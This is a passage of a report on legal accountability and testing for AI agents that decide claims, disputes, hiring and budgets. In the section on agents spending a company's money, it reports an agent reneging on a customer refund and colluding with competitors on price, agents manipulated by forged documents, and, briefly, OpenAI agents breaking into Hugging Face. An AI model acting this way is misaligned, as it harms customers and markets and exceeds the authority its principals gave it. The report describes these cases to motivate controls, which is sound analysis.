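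The first case to raise the issue ended without resolving it. John LaPaglia, a customer of the video game store Steam, lost an arbitration against its owner, Valve, and asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. His lawyer's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) alleged that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, but the arbitrator issued the award 15 days after the last brief, over the Christmas period. According to the petition, he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article and wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The award also included claims that neither side had presented, such as that the children's game platform Roblox had done well with horror elements.

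LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested it had. Valve called this his only evidence and pointed out that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the petition in December 2025 because the case did not involve more than $75,000.

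ChatGPT's opinion deserves almost no weight, and a fast award proves little. LaPaglia's complaint about the unsupported facts is stronger, because he had no chance to answer them, which would be unfair whoever wrote the paragraph. His two other grounds did not depend on AI. He said the arbitrator had merged his case with 22 others without his consent and had refused to hear an expert report on Valve's market share.

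The dismissal matters for ordinary consumers, whose disputes rarely reach $75,000. Federal courts have only limited jurisdiction over requests to confirm or vacate awards (De Carvalho and Unikowsky, 2025, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*), so a consumer with a small award will usually have to go to state court.

A Canadian court did reach the merits in April 2026. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, an arbitrator had decided a healthcare dispute in favour of the health authority. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award, the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026).

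The Quebec court annulled the award because fake authorities were at the core of its reasoning, not because the arbitrator used AI as such. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award may stand if the arbitrator used AI only minimally or in a secondary role. Anyone with a legal database could check the fake authorities, but an arbitrator who adopts an AI draft with real citations and poor reasoning would be much harder to catch.

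California Governor Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and it should apply from 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Arbitrators who rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment.

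Daily Journal predicted that an earlier draft would make the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California, and Reed Smith (2026) similarly thought that the draft would prevent California-based arbitrations from using it. The legislature later dropped a clause on independent analysis but kept the ban on delegation. The association can argue that its human arbitrator makes the whole decision and the tool only prepares material. That argument is hard to reconcile with the word "any", since analysing the issues and proposing an outcome look like parts of deciding. However, the act sets no specific penalty for arbitrators, and Horton warns that federal arbitration law may override a categorical state ban.

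### Platform complaints, payment disputes and courts

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms, except those run by small companies, at least six months after a decision to challenge the removal of a post, the suspension of an account or the loss of advertising income. The platform may let software make the original decision, but it must resolve the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". These rules have covered all such platforms since February 2024.

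The act does not limit how many complaints one person may supervise. A platform could have an agent draft 1,000 replies an hour while an employee watches a dashboard, and claim that the employee supervised them all. The act also lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement.

The rules for payment disputes set deadlines but don't require a human to decide. A US credit card issuer must generally acknowledge a written billing complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. If it rejects the complaint, it must explain why in writing. An agent could meet all of these requirements. A customer whose complaint fails can go to a regulator or sue, but few will do either over a $60 purchase.

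The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems meant to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also includes systems for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects on the parties. The list excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. The Act's preamble says the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity", but it does not ban a system for lacking a judge. A platform's own complaints team is probably not alternative dispute resolution, so the Act is unlikely to cover an agent used there.

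American judges have had less formal guidance. In February 2026 a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in an election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court cited Senator Chuck Grassley's comment that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". A Northwestern University survey of federal judges (2026) found broad adoption of AI, but only 112 of the 502 judges surveyed replied, and those who use AI may have been more willing to reply.

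### Comparing AI with human judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Posner and Saran, 2025, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*). The experiment's four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent or departed from it.

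Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but failed. The result for judges is uncertain because there were only 31 of them, about eight for each of the four versions. GPT-4o is also well behind current models.

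In a later experiment, Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 which state's law governed a car accident, a question that 61 federal judges had already answered. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so about half the time. This suggests that AI can apply a clear rule more consistently than judges. Whether that makes it a better judge depends on what the parties want. Two companies arguing over an invoice may prefer strict consistency, but a tenant facing eviction may need someone who will notice that the rule fits her case badly. Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

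The best evidence from working courts comes from Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on law and technology. The third took the general course without receiving the tool. Training judges to use JudgeGPT increased its use fourfold.

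Courts where more judges had the specific training resolved more cases. A district with median exposure resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a 6.3% increase, and appeal rates fell slightly. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent saved $38.50, or at least $10 under cautious assumptions.

The study is large, and its random assignment makes it convincing on speed. Its evidence on quality is weaker because people appeal only if they can afford to and think they might win. It tested a tool that judges used mainly for legal research and drafting, so it supports giving judges an assistant but offers little evidence for letting an agent decide.

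### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Public budgets affect people most directly when a formula sets each person's share. Medicaid, the public health programme for Americans on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to allot this kind of help. These formulas were not AI agents and were much easier to inspect.

In Arkansas, nurses used to assess people and set their weekly hours of help by professional judgement. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that used about 60 answers from a questionnaire to sort each person into one of roughly two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours a week, and the algorithm gave her 32, though her condition had not improved. The nurse could not explain the result or change it.

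Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the lawsuit revealed errors the state had missed. The software supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes, and the system had miscoded cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge struck down the method because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. Advocates had also argued in federal court that people could not contest a cut without a real explanation.

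Idaho's formula set a yearly budget in dollars for each adult with developmental disabilities. In simplified form it was a regression:

*B = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ*

Here *B* is the person's budget, each *x* is a fact from the assessment, such as whether she needs help with eating, and each *b* is the amount that fact adds or subtracts. The state estimated the *b* values from past spending. If those records were wrong or unrepresentative, the error would affect everyone's budget, however carefully the assessor filled in the form.

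When budgets fell sharply in 2011, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. After a court ordered disclosure, it emerged that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as incomplete or implausible before fitting the formula. The state's own tests had also found unexplained differences between regions.

Courts found due process violations in both Idaho's notices and its budget formula. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting people who had received notices without an adequate explanation. In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula itself was too unreliable, which means that explaining it clearly would not have been enough. He required regular testing and better help for people who wanted to challenge a budget.

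These rulings apply a principle from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before ending their benefits. Under a later case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts must weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. An agent could make individual explanations cheaper to write, which would weaken a state's excuse for leaving them out. But an explanation the agent writes afterwards is useless if it does not match how the agent reached the number.

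### Federal AI rules and the 2025 spending cuts

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to essential government services. The uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact include decisions on federal benefits.

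Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and a way for affected people to seek a remedy. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum would not have applied to the Arkansas or Idaho formula, because it covers federal agencies and states ran those programmes. It also gives individuals no new right to sue.

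In early 2025 an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to find Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported that it gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the work was "munchable", meaning dispensable. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also misread their values, listing around 1,100 at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands. The engineer acknowledged mistakes and said nobody should simply act on the code's output. The department said that staff reviewed the contracts, but any reviewer who relied on the wrong values would have misjudged the savings.

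DOGE staff used ChatGPT in a similar way at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. Court filings show that staff gave it short grant descriptions, asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, and told it to answer in under 120 characters. The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and ChatGPT reportedly flagged a grant for a museum's new heating and cooling system. In July 2025 a federal judge found that a group of authors would probably succeed in arguing that the cancellations violated the First Amendment.

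Both episodes came before the deadline for the new safeguards. Even now, an agency could argue that a museum grant is not an essential government service and so falls outside the high-impact rules. The argument would be weaker for a contract that keeps a veterans' hospital running.

### Agents that spend a company's money

Few special laws apply when a company lets an agent divide its budget or spend from it, so the company's main protection is ordinary financial controls. A 2025 test by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs showed why these controls matter. For about a month, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and let employees talk it into discounts. Its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

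For a second trial, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, stricter procedures and a second agent as chief executive. The shop did better, seemingly mostly because of the procedures. The chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In a related trial at the Wall Street Journal, reporters used forged board documents to persuade the agents to give goods away, and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

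Models have since become far better at making money. In a simulation that Andon Labs reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a year. It also promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it, and coordinated prices with competitors. A company that judged this agent only by its profit would have given it a larger budget.

Three controls follow from these trials:

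- **Limits outside the agent.** A bank or payment system should reject spending over the limit. An instruction in a prompt is something a persuasive customer can argue with.
- **Limits on totals.** A cap of $500 per payment still allows $100,000 a day if the agent makes 200 payments, so the company also needs daily and per-supplier caps.
- **Separate approval.** Accountants have long kept the person who requests a payment from approving it. A second agent built on the same model is a poor substitute, because the same forged document may fool both.

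Separate approval of a general budget means comparing the agent's preferred plan with alternatives, not just signing it. If an agent proposes moving $2 million from training to advertising, the finance director should see at least one serious alternative and know who would lose under each plan.

### Who can challenge a budget decision

American law has distinguished decisions about individuals from general ones for more than a century. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear property owners before charging each of them for paving a street. Seven years later it held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver without hearing every owner, because people had to use politics to contest a decision that affected so many of them.

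If an agent cuts a disabled person's hours of care from 56 to 32, she can demand reasons and a hearing. If the agent instead advises legislators to cut the whole programme by 10% and they agree, she might lose just as much, but she can usually only lobby them or vote against them, unless the cut breaks some other law.

Grants and contracts fall between the two. An organisation can sue if the government cancels its grant, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court let the government keep withholding money from cancelled health research grants. The Court indicated that claims for the money belonged in a specialist court. Patients who might have benefited from the research have no comparable claim. Inside a company, a department that loses its budget can appeal only to its managers, and courts rarely second-guess a spending decision that directors made in good faith.

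Public comment is one way to challenge a general formula before it is applied to anyone. Arkansas had to publish its method and take comments first, and it lost its case because it didn't. Nobody outside DOGE had a chance to comment on the words "at all" before ChatGPT applied them to more than a thousand grants.

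## Settling who answers for the agent's decisions

After an agent makes a wrong decision, somebody has to compensate the person it harmed, and somebody has to stop the agent from repeating the mistake. Courts deal mainly with compensation, often years later, so the deployer has to settle in advance who can change or stop the agent.

A deployer can rarely escape liability by blaming its software. It is less clear whether the company that built the software is also liable. The leading American case on that question concerns job applications.

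### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety, depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

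In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He alleged that Workday, through its screening tools, discriminated by race, age and disability, both intentionally and by disparate impact. The federal laws he mainly relied on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that as a software vendor it was neither.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the disparate impact claims against Workday proceed. The anti-discrimination laws at issue define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Here "agent" has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another, so the alleged agent is Workday, not its software. Judge Rita Lin held that an outside company can be liable if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform,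 such as rejecting applicants, whether or not the company uses software to do the work.

She was worried about a gap in liability. At the hearing she described a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be either.

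Lin also limited who counts as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its software plays no part in choosing whom to hire. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds candidates for employers.

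One weakness in the ruling is that it fits poorly with ordinary agency law, in which an agent works subject to the control of the person it acts for. Lin noted that Workday's customers allegedly did not have tight control over it, which was one of her reasons for holding that Workday could be liable separately. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can switch off features, override individual results or cancel the contract. This seems right for an employer that can do these things, but it is less convincing if the vendor offers one fixed ranking that nobody outside can inspect.

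The theory has also lost some official support. The EEOC had backed Mobley before it withdrew its AI guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Chang argues that this should not matter because the theory depends on the wording of the statutes. But Lin is a trial judge, so her rulings do not bind other courts.

A deployer can use the spreadsheet example to judge its own position. If a vendor's model ranks the retailer's 2,000 applicants by its own measure of fit, the vendor looks much like Workday. If the retailer tells a general-purpose chatbot to reject everyone with an employment gap of more than six months, the retailer chose the criterion and the chatbot's maker looks more like the spreadsheet company. An instruction to "pick the strongest candidates" is harder to classify, because the model decides what "strongest"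 means. The retailer can be liable in all three cases, because holding the vendor liable under Lin's theory does not release the employer.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, in which other people can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". A person belongs to this group if:

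- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
- the result was not a recommendation to hire
- the employer received that result, or the software rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that it does not recommend candidates. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She said that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation but left open whether anything below "strong" would.

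Workday also told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its platform in this period. That number is a poor measure of the collective's size because it counts applications rather than people and, as Lin noted, does not account for the limits in the collective's definition.

The plaintiffs later added claims under California's civil rights law. According to HR Dive, Lin found in March 2026 that these claims lacked a sufficient link to the state, so the plaintiffs amended their complaint to say that Workday designs and controls the tools from its California headquarters. On 22 June, Lin let the claims proceed, even for applicants and jobs outside California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday can be directly liable under this law for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs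 do not first have to prove that a particular employer broke the law.

The same ruling let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it.

The plaintiffs say Workday's software screened them out. Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

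Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose a recruiter personally makes every decision but opens only the applications marked "strong". The customer decided, as Workday says, but the score determined which applications the recruiter read. Lin's theory covers this case because it requires only that the vendor participate in the decision.

By September 2026 the plaintiffs were also asking for class status, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings and reports that Lin will hear the two motions on 9 March 2027.

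Workday is also trying to end the age claim by arguing that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have accepted this argument in other cases. Mealey's *Workday* (2026) reports that the company was still seeking an early appeal on this point in July. A win would not end the claims about race, sex and disability.

### Proving that the software scored someone

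Workday argues in its November filings that there is "no evidence" its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. A rejected applicant can't easily answer this, because she knows which companies she applied to but usually can't tell whether an employer had switched on the AI features or what score she got.

Lin had tried to address this in August 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants list the employers they applied to, and an outside administrator checks those names against Workday's list of customers that used the AI features. Applicants with a match may join the case, though a match shows only that the AI could have scored them. The lawyers then seek the actual results from the employers, and the plaintiffs must eventually prove that the software did not recommend them.

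According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also compared the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations. 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, but the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from both groups. A quick rejection is therefore weaker evidence that a disputed feature was responsible. A rejection email sent at 1:50 a.m. could come from a simple rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a work permit.

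But the comparison is weak evidence of whether the AI is biased. People joined the case because employers had turned them down or ignored them, so their experiences would look similar even if the software marked down every applicant over 40. Comparing the scores of older and younger applicants for the same jobs at the 112 employers would be more useful. Workday says the data contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years as a substitute for age.

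The dispute also affects employers that Mobley did not sue, because the lawyers need their records. An employer may be unable to defend itself or blame the vendor without a record of whether the AI scored a particular applicant, what the result was and who saw it.

### Colorado divides the fault

Under Colorado's new act on automated decisions, the state's existing discrimination laws can make either the developer or the deployer liable for decisions made from 1 January 2027. Courts must divide fault according to each company's share. Individuals can still bring these claims, and the act's exemption for organisations covered by HIPAA does not cover its liability rules.

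Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000 from the retailer and its vendor. The court puts 70% of the fault on the vendor for a biased ranking and 30% on the retailer for ignoring a warning about it. Their contract says the retailer will cover all the vendor's losses. The Colorado General Assembly made such a clause void where it protects a company from liability for its own discrimination, so the vendor still bears its $70,000.

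The act does not create joint liability, under which the applicant could collect the full amount from either company. If the vendor has gone bankrupt and no other law makes the retailer jointly liable, she may receive only $30,000.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This gives developers a reason to write narrow terms of use. But a developer that advertises faster shortlists would struggle to argue that it never meant its tool to influence hiring, whatever its terms say. If the deployer misused the product and the developer had supplied the required documentation, the developer can still enforce a clause that makes the deployer cover the developer's losses.

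The ban on shifting liability applies only to discrimination. An insurer's contract can still leave it with the whole cost when an agent misreads storm records, so the insurer has to negotiate its share of that cost before signing.

### Losses outside EU product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It holds manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, without requiring proof of negligence, and a contract cannot exclude that liability towards the injured person. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

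It also helps with the kind of proof the Workday plaintiffs lack. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

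The directive does not help most people affected by the decisions this report covers, because it compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, along with losses that follow from them. According to its preamble, purely economic loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Laura could not use the directive to recover AUD 250 for a refused claim, even if she lived in Berlin, and a rejected job applicant could not use it to recover lost wages.

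A patient might have a claim if an agent's faulty refusal delayed her treatment and her condition got worse, because worsened health is a personal injury. Medically recognised psychological harm also counts. She would still have to link the injury to a defect in the software, and the manufacturer could argue that the insurer or her doctor caused the delay.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. People with financial losses or discrimination claims therefore have to rely on contracts, national liability law, equality law or the GDPR.

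### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can also be liable for what its system tells people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

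Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer named Moffatt. In February 2024 the tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

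The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning should apply to many customer-facing agents. If a claims agent tells Laura to throw out her food because the insurer will pay, and she does so before anyone photographs it, the insurer should not be able to use the missing photographs against her. Moffatt won because he relied on wrong information that the airline had carelessly given him. A customer whose insurer simply refuses a valid claim would normally sue under her policy instead.

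### AI exclusions in liability insurance

Developers and deployers can be less certain than before that their own liability insurance will cover these claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional services and fiduciary duties. It excludes claims connected with almost any actual or alleged use of AI.

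The broader exclusion matters more for the decisions discussed here. General liability policies mostly cover injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. An employer would usually rely on employment practices insurance for a discrimination claim, and a claims company on professional liability insurance for a wrongly refused claim. If such a policy excludes anything "arising out of" AI, the insurer could try to avoid paying even when the agent only summarised the file.

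Insurers have become more cautious since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026), Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurance firm Resilience says that many have "tapped their brakes" and that their policy amendments on AI will keep changing, so a deployer should check the wording at every renewal. Claims Journal also reports that global cyber insurance rates fell for the 13th quarter in a row, which gives buyers of that cover some bargaining power.

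Colorado's act voids contracts that pass one company's share of liability to the other, but it allows companies to insure against their own share. An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, whereas a customer with little bargaining power may accept the risk without knowing what it is.

### A responsibility table for one claims agent

Suppose Laura's insurer buys its claims agent from a developer. Before launch, it could assign responsibility like this, with a person's name beside every role:

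| Power | Who holds it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Claims operations manager | A colleague first reruns past claims; the developer cannot edit the live prompt |
| Approve an update | Head of claims | The developer gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version available until she approves |
| Stop the agent | Any claims handler, for refusals of one type of claim; head of claims, for everything | Staff take over the affected claims; only the head of claims can restart the agent |
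| Sign a denial | Claims handler | The handler has read the evidence and can pay the claim without asking permission |
| Pay for an error | The insurer, from the claims department's budget | It pays the customer first, then seeks the developer's share; the handler never pays |

The insurer needs the developer to agree to some of this. Colorado requires notice of important updates only "within a reasonable time", which could mean after the update has gone live. An insurer that wants to test updates first needs the developer to promise advance notice in the contract, and the developer may need the same promise from the model maker.

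If the legal department pays for the agent's errors, the head of claims sees only the savings from faster decisions. Charging the errors to her own budget gives her a reason to be careful when approving updates to the agent, but it could also tempt her to resist compensating customers who complain. Someone outside her department should therefore have the final say on disputed payments.

The usual failure is to name the handler in every row that matters but give her only the power to sign. Suppose the agent uses the wrong weather station for Laura's street and recommends refusing 40 claims. The handler spots the mistake in three files and pays those claims, but signs the other 37 refusals. She reports the problem to IT, which says the developer controls the station data. The developer replies that the insurer chose the data source. When the complaints arrive, her signature is on every refusal,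 so she takes the blame for a system she didn't control, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review would not prevent this. The reviewer must have authority to "approve, modify, or override" a decision, but need not be able to change the system that keeps producing the same mistake. The EU AI Act will go further and require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it, but Laura's claims agent is not high-risk.

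Letting any handler pause the agent's refusals will cause some false alarms, and staff will have to process more claims by hand. The extra work is modest if the agent can keep approving straightforward payments during a pause.

The insurer can test the table with a drill before launch. A manager tells one handler that the agent is using the wrong weather station, then times how long the handler takes to stop the refusals for the whole street. If the handler has to call someone who is not in the table, the insurer has left out a person who controls the agent.

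## Testing the agent before it is used

Before launch, the deployer needs to know how often the agent decides wrongly and whom those errors hurt. A developer's test results answer this only partly, because each customer gives the agent different instructions, documents and cases. The deployer's own test has six steps:

1. Define a correct decision in writing.
2. Collect cases with answers that people have good reason to trust.
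3. Count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.
4. Compare the results for different groups of people.
5. Test the whole chain, from the first form to the final letter, including the staff, who may copy a biased recommendation.
6. Compare the results with launch conditions set before the test began.

### Defining a correct decision

A correct decision is easiest to define for insurance claims. The decision on Laura's claim is correct if the insurer pays what it owes under her policy, given the facts in the file. In a dispute, two arbitrators may reasonably disagree, so some test cases need more than one acceptable answer. For a budget, a test can check whether the agent kept to the formula and the spending limits, but not whether it chose the best use of the money.

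Hiring agents are the hardest to test because an employer learns how well applicants do the job only if it hires them. As a workable substitute, experienced recruiters can decide which applicants meet the job's written requirements, and the employer can then check whether the agent advances those applicants.

### Why past decisions make a poor answer key

The cheapest way to test the agent is to compare its decisions with those in the company's old files, but this measures only whether the agent agrees with the staff. If handlers wrongly refused every food claim on Laura's street, an agent that also refuses them scores higher than one that pays them. Old files may also reflect old policy wording or leave out something the handler learned by phone.

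A better method is independent double review, in which two experts decide each case without seeing the original decision, the agent's answer or each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreement. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of language models on insurance claims, used four claims experts in two pairs to check about a tenth of its groups of related cases. Each pair agreed on about 91% of judgements, with a kappa just above 0.8. Kappa discounts agreement by luck and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A deployer should also measure how often its experts agree, because an agent's score of 95% is not meaningful on questions where the experts agree only 85% of the time.

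Cases settled on appeal are also useful, since people have already argued over the evidence. Testers can use them to check whether the agent repeats known mistakes, but not to estimate its overall error rate, because appealed cases are not a random sample.

Some testers use another AI model to grade the agent's answers. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) reports that its AI grader agreed with human marking more than 95% of the time on 100 held-out samples, though only one expert marked them. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which AI graders were systematically biased even though they almost always gave the same verdict when they graded an answer again.

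### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose 900 of 1,000 test claims are valid. An agent that pays every claim is 90% accurate. An agent that rejects all the invalid claims but also refuses 100 valid ones has the same accuracy, even though it harms 100 customers. The deployer should therefore report wrongful refusals as a share of valid claims, and wrongful payments as a share of invalid ones.

*InsClaimBench* gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,780 motor, property and health claims. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Human experts correctly decided 97% of the claims in their sample. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the claim files, so real paperwork may be messier. Newer models may do better.

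The study also shows why testing an agent's skills separately is not enough. The best score on individual rules was 95.5%, but no model got every rule right in more than 37% of claims. Each claim involves about 23 rules, so if errors were independent, a model with 95.5% accuracy on each rule would get them all right in about 35% of claims (0.955²³).

The testers then changed one fact in a claim so that part of the correct answer changed. Models failed to update their judgement in 29% to 40% of the cases where they had judged that part correctly in the original claim. They also reached some correct payouts through wrong reasoning. A deployer should therefore mark the reasons as well as the result, because a customer who gets the wrong reason for a refusal cannot contest it properly.

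### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an agent advances 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, the rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

A significance test estimates how easily chance could produce a gap this large if the agent treated both groups alike. The agent advanced 430 of all 1,100 applicants, or 39.1%, so:

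*z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √[0.391 × 0.609 × (1/1,000 + 1/100)] ≈ 1.95*

The usual 5% threshold is 1.96. The agent fails the four-fifths rule, but the result just misses statistical significance.

The employer should not treat a result that narrowly misses statistical significance as evidence that the agent is fair. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.55 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage to none. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be about 6.2. The four-fifths rule is also fragile in small samples, since two more successes in group B would have raised the ratio to 0.80. In very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the agent advances 40% of one group and 39% of another, with 100,000 people in each, the difference is highly significant, but the ratio is 0.975, well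 above the 0.80 threshold.

A small gap between groups grows when applicants must pass several stages. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and each of three stages passes 50% of group A and 45% of group B. The ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's is 0.9 at every stage, which looks fine. But 125 people from group A and only 91 from group B pass all three stages, a ratio of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

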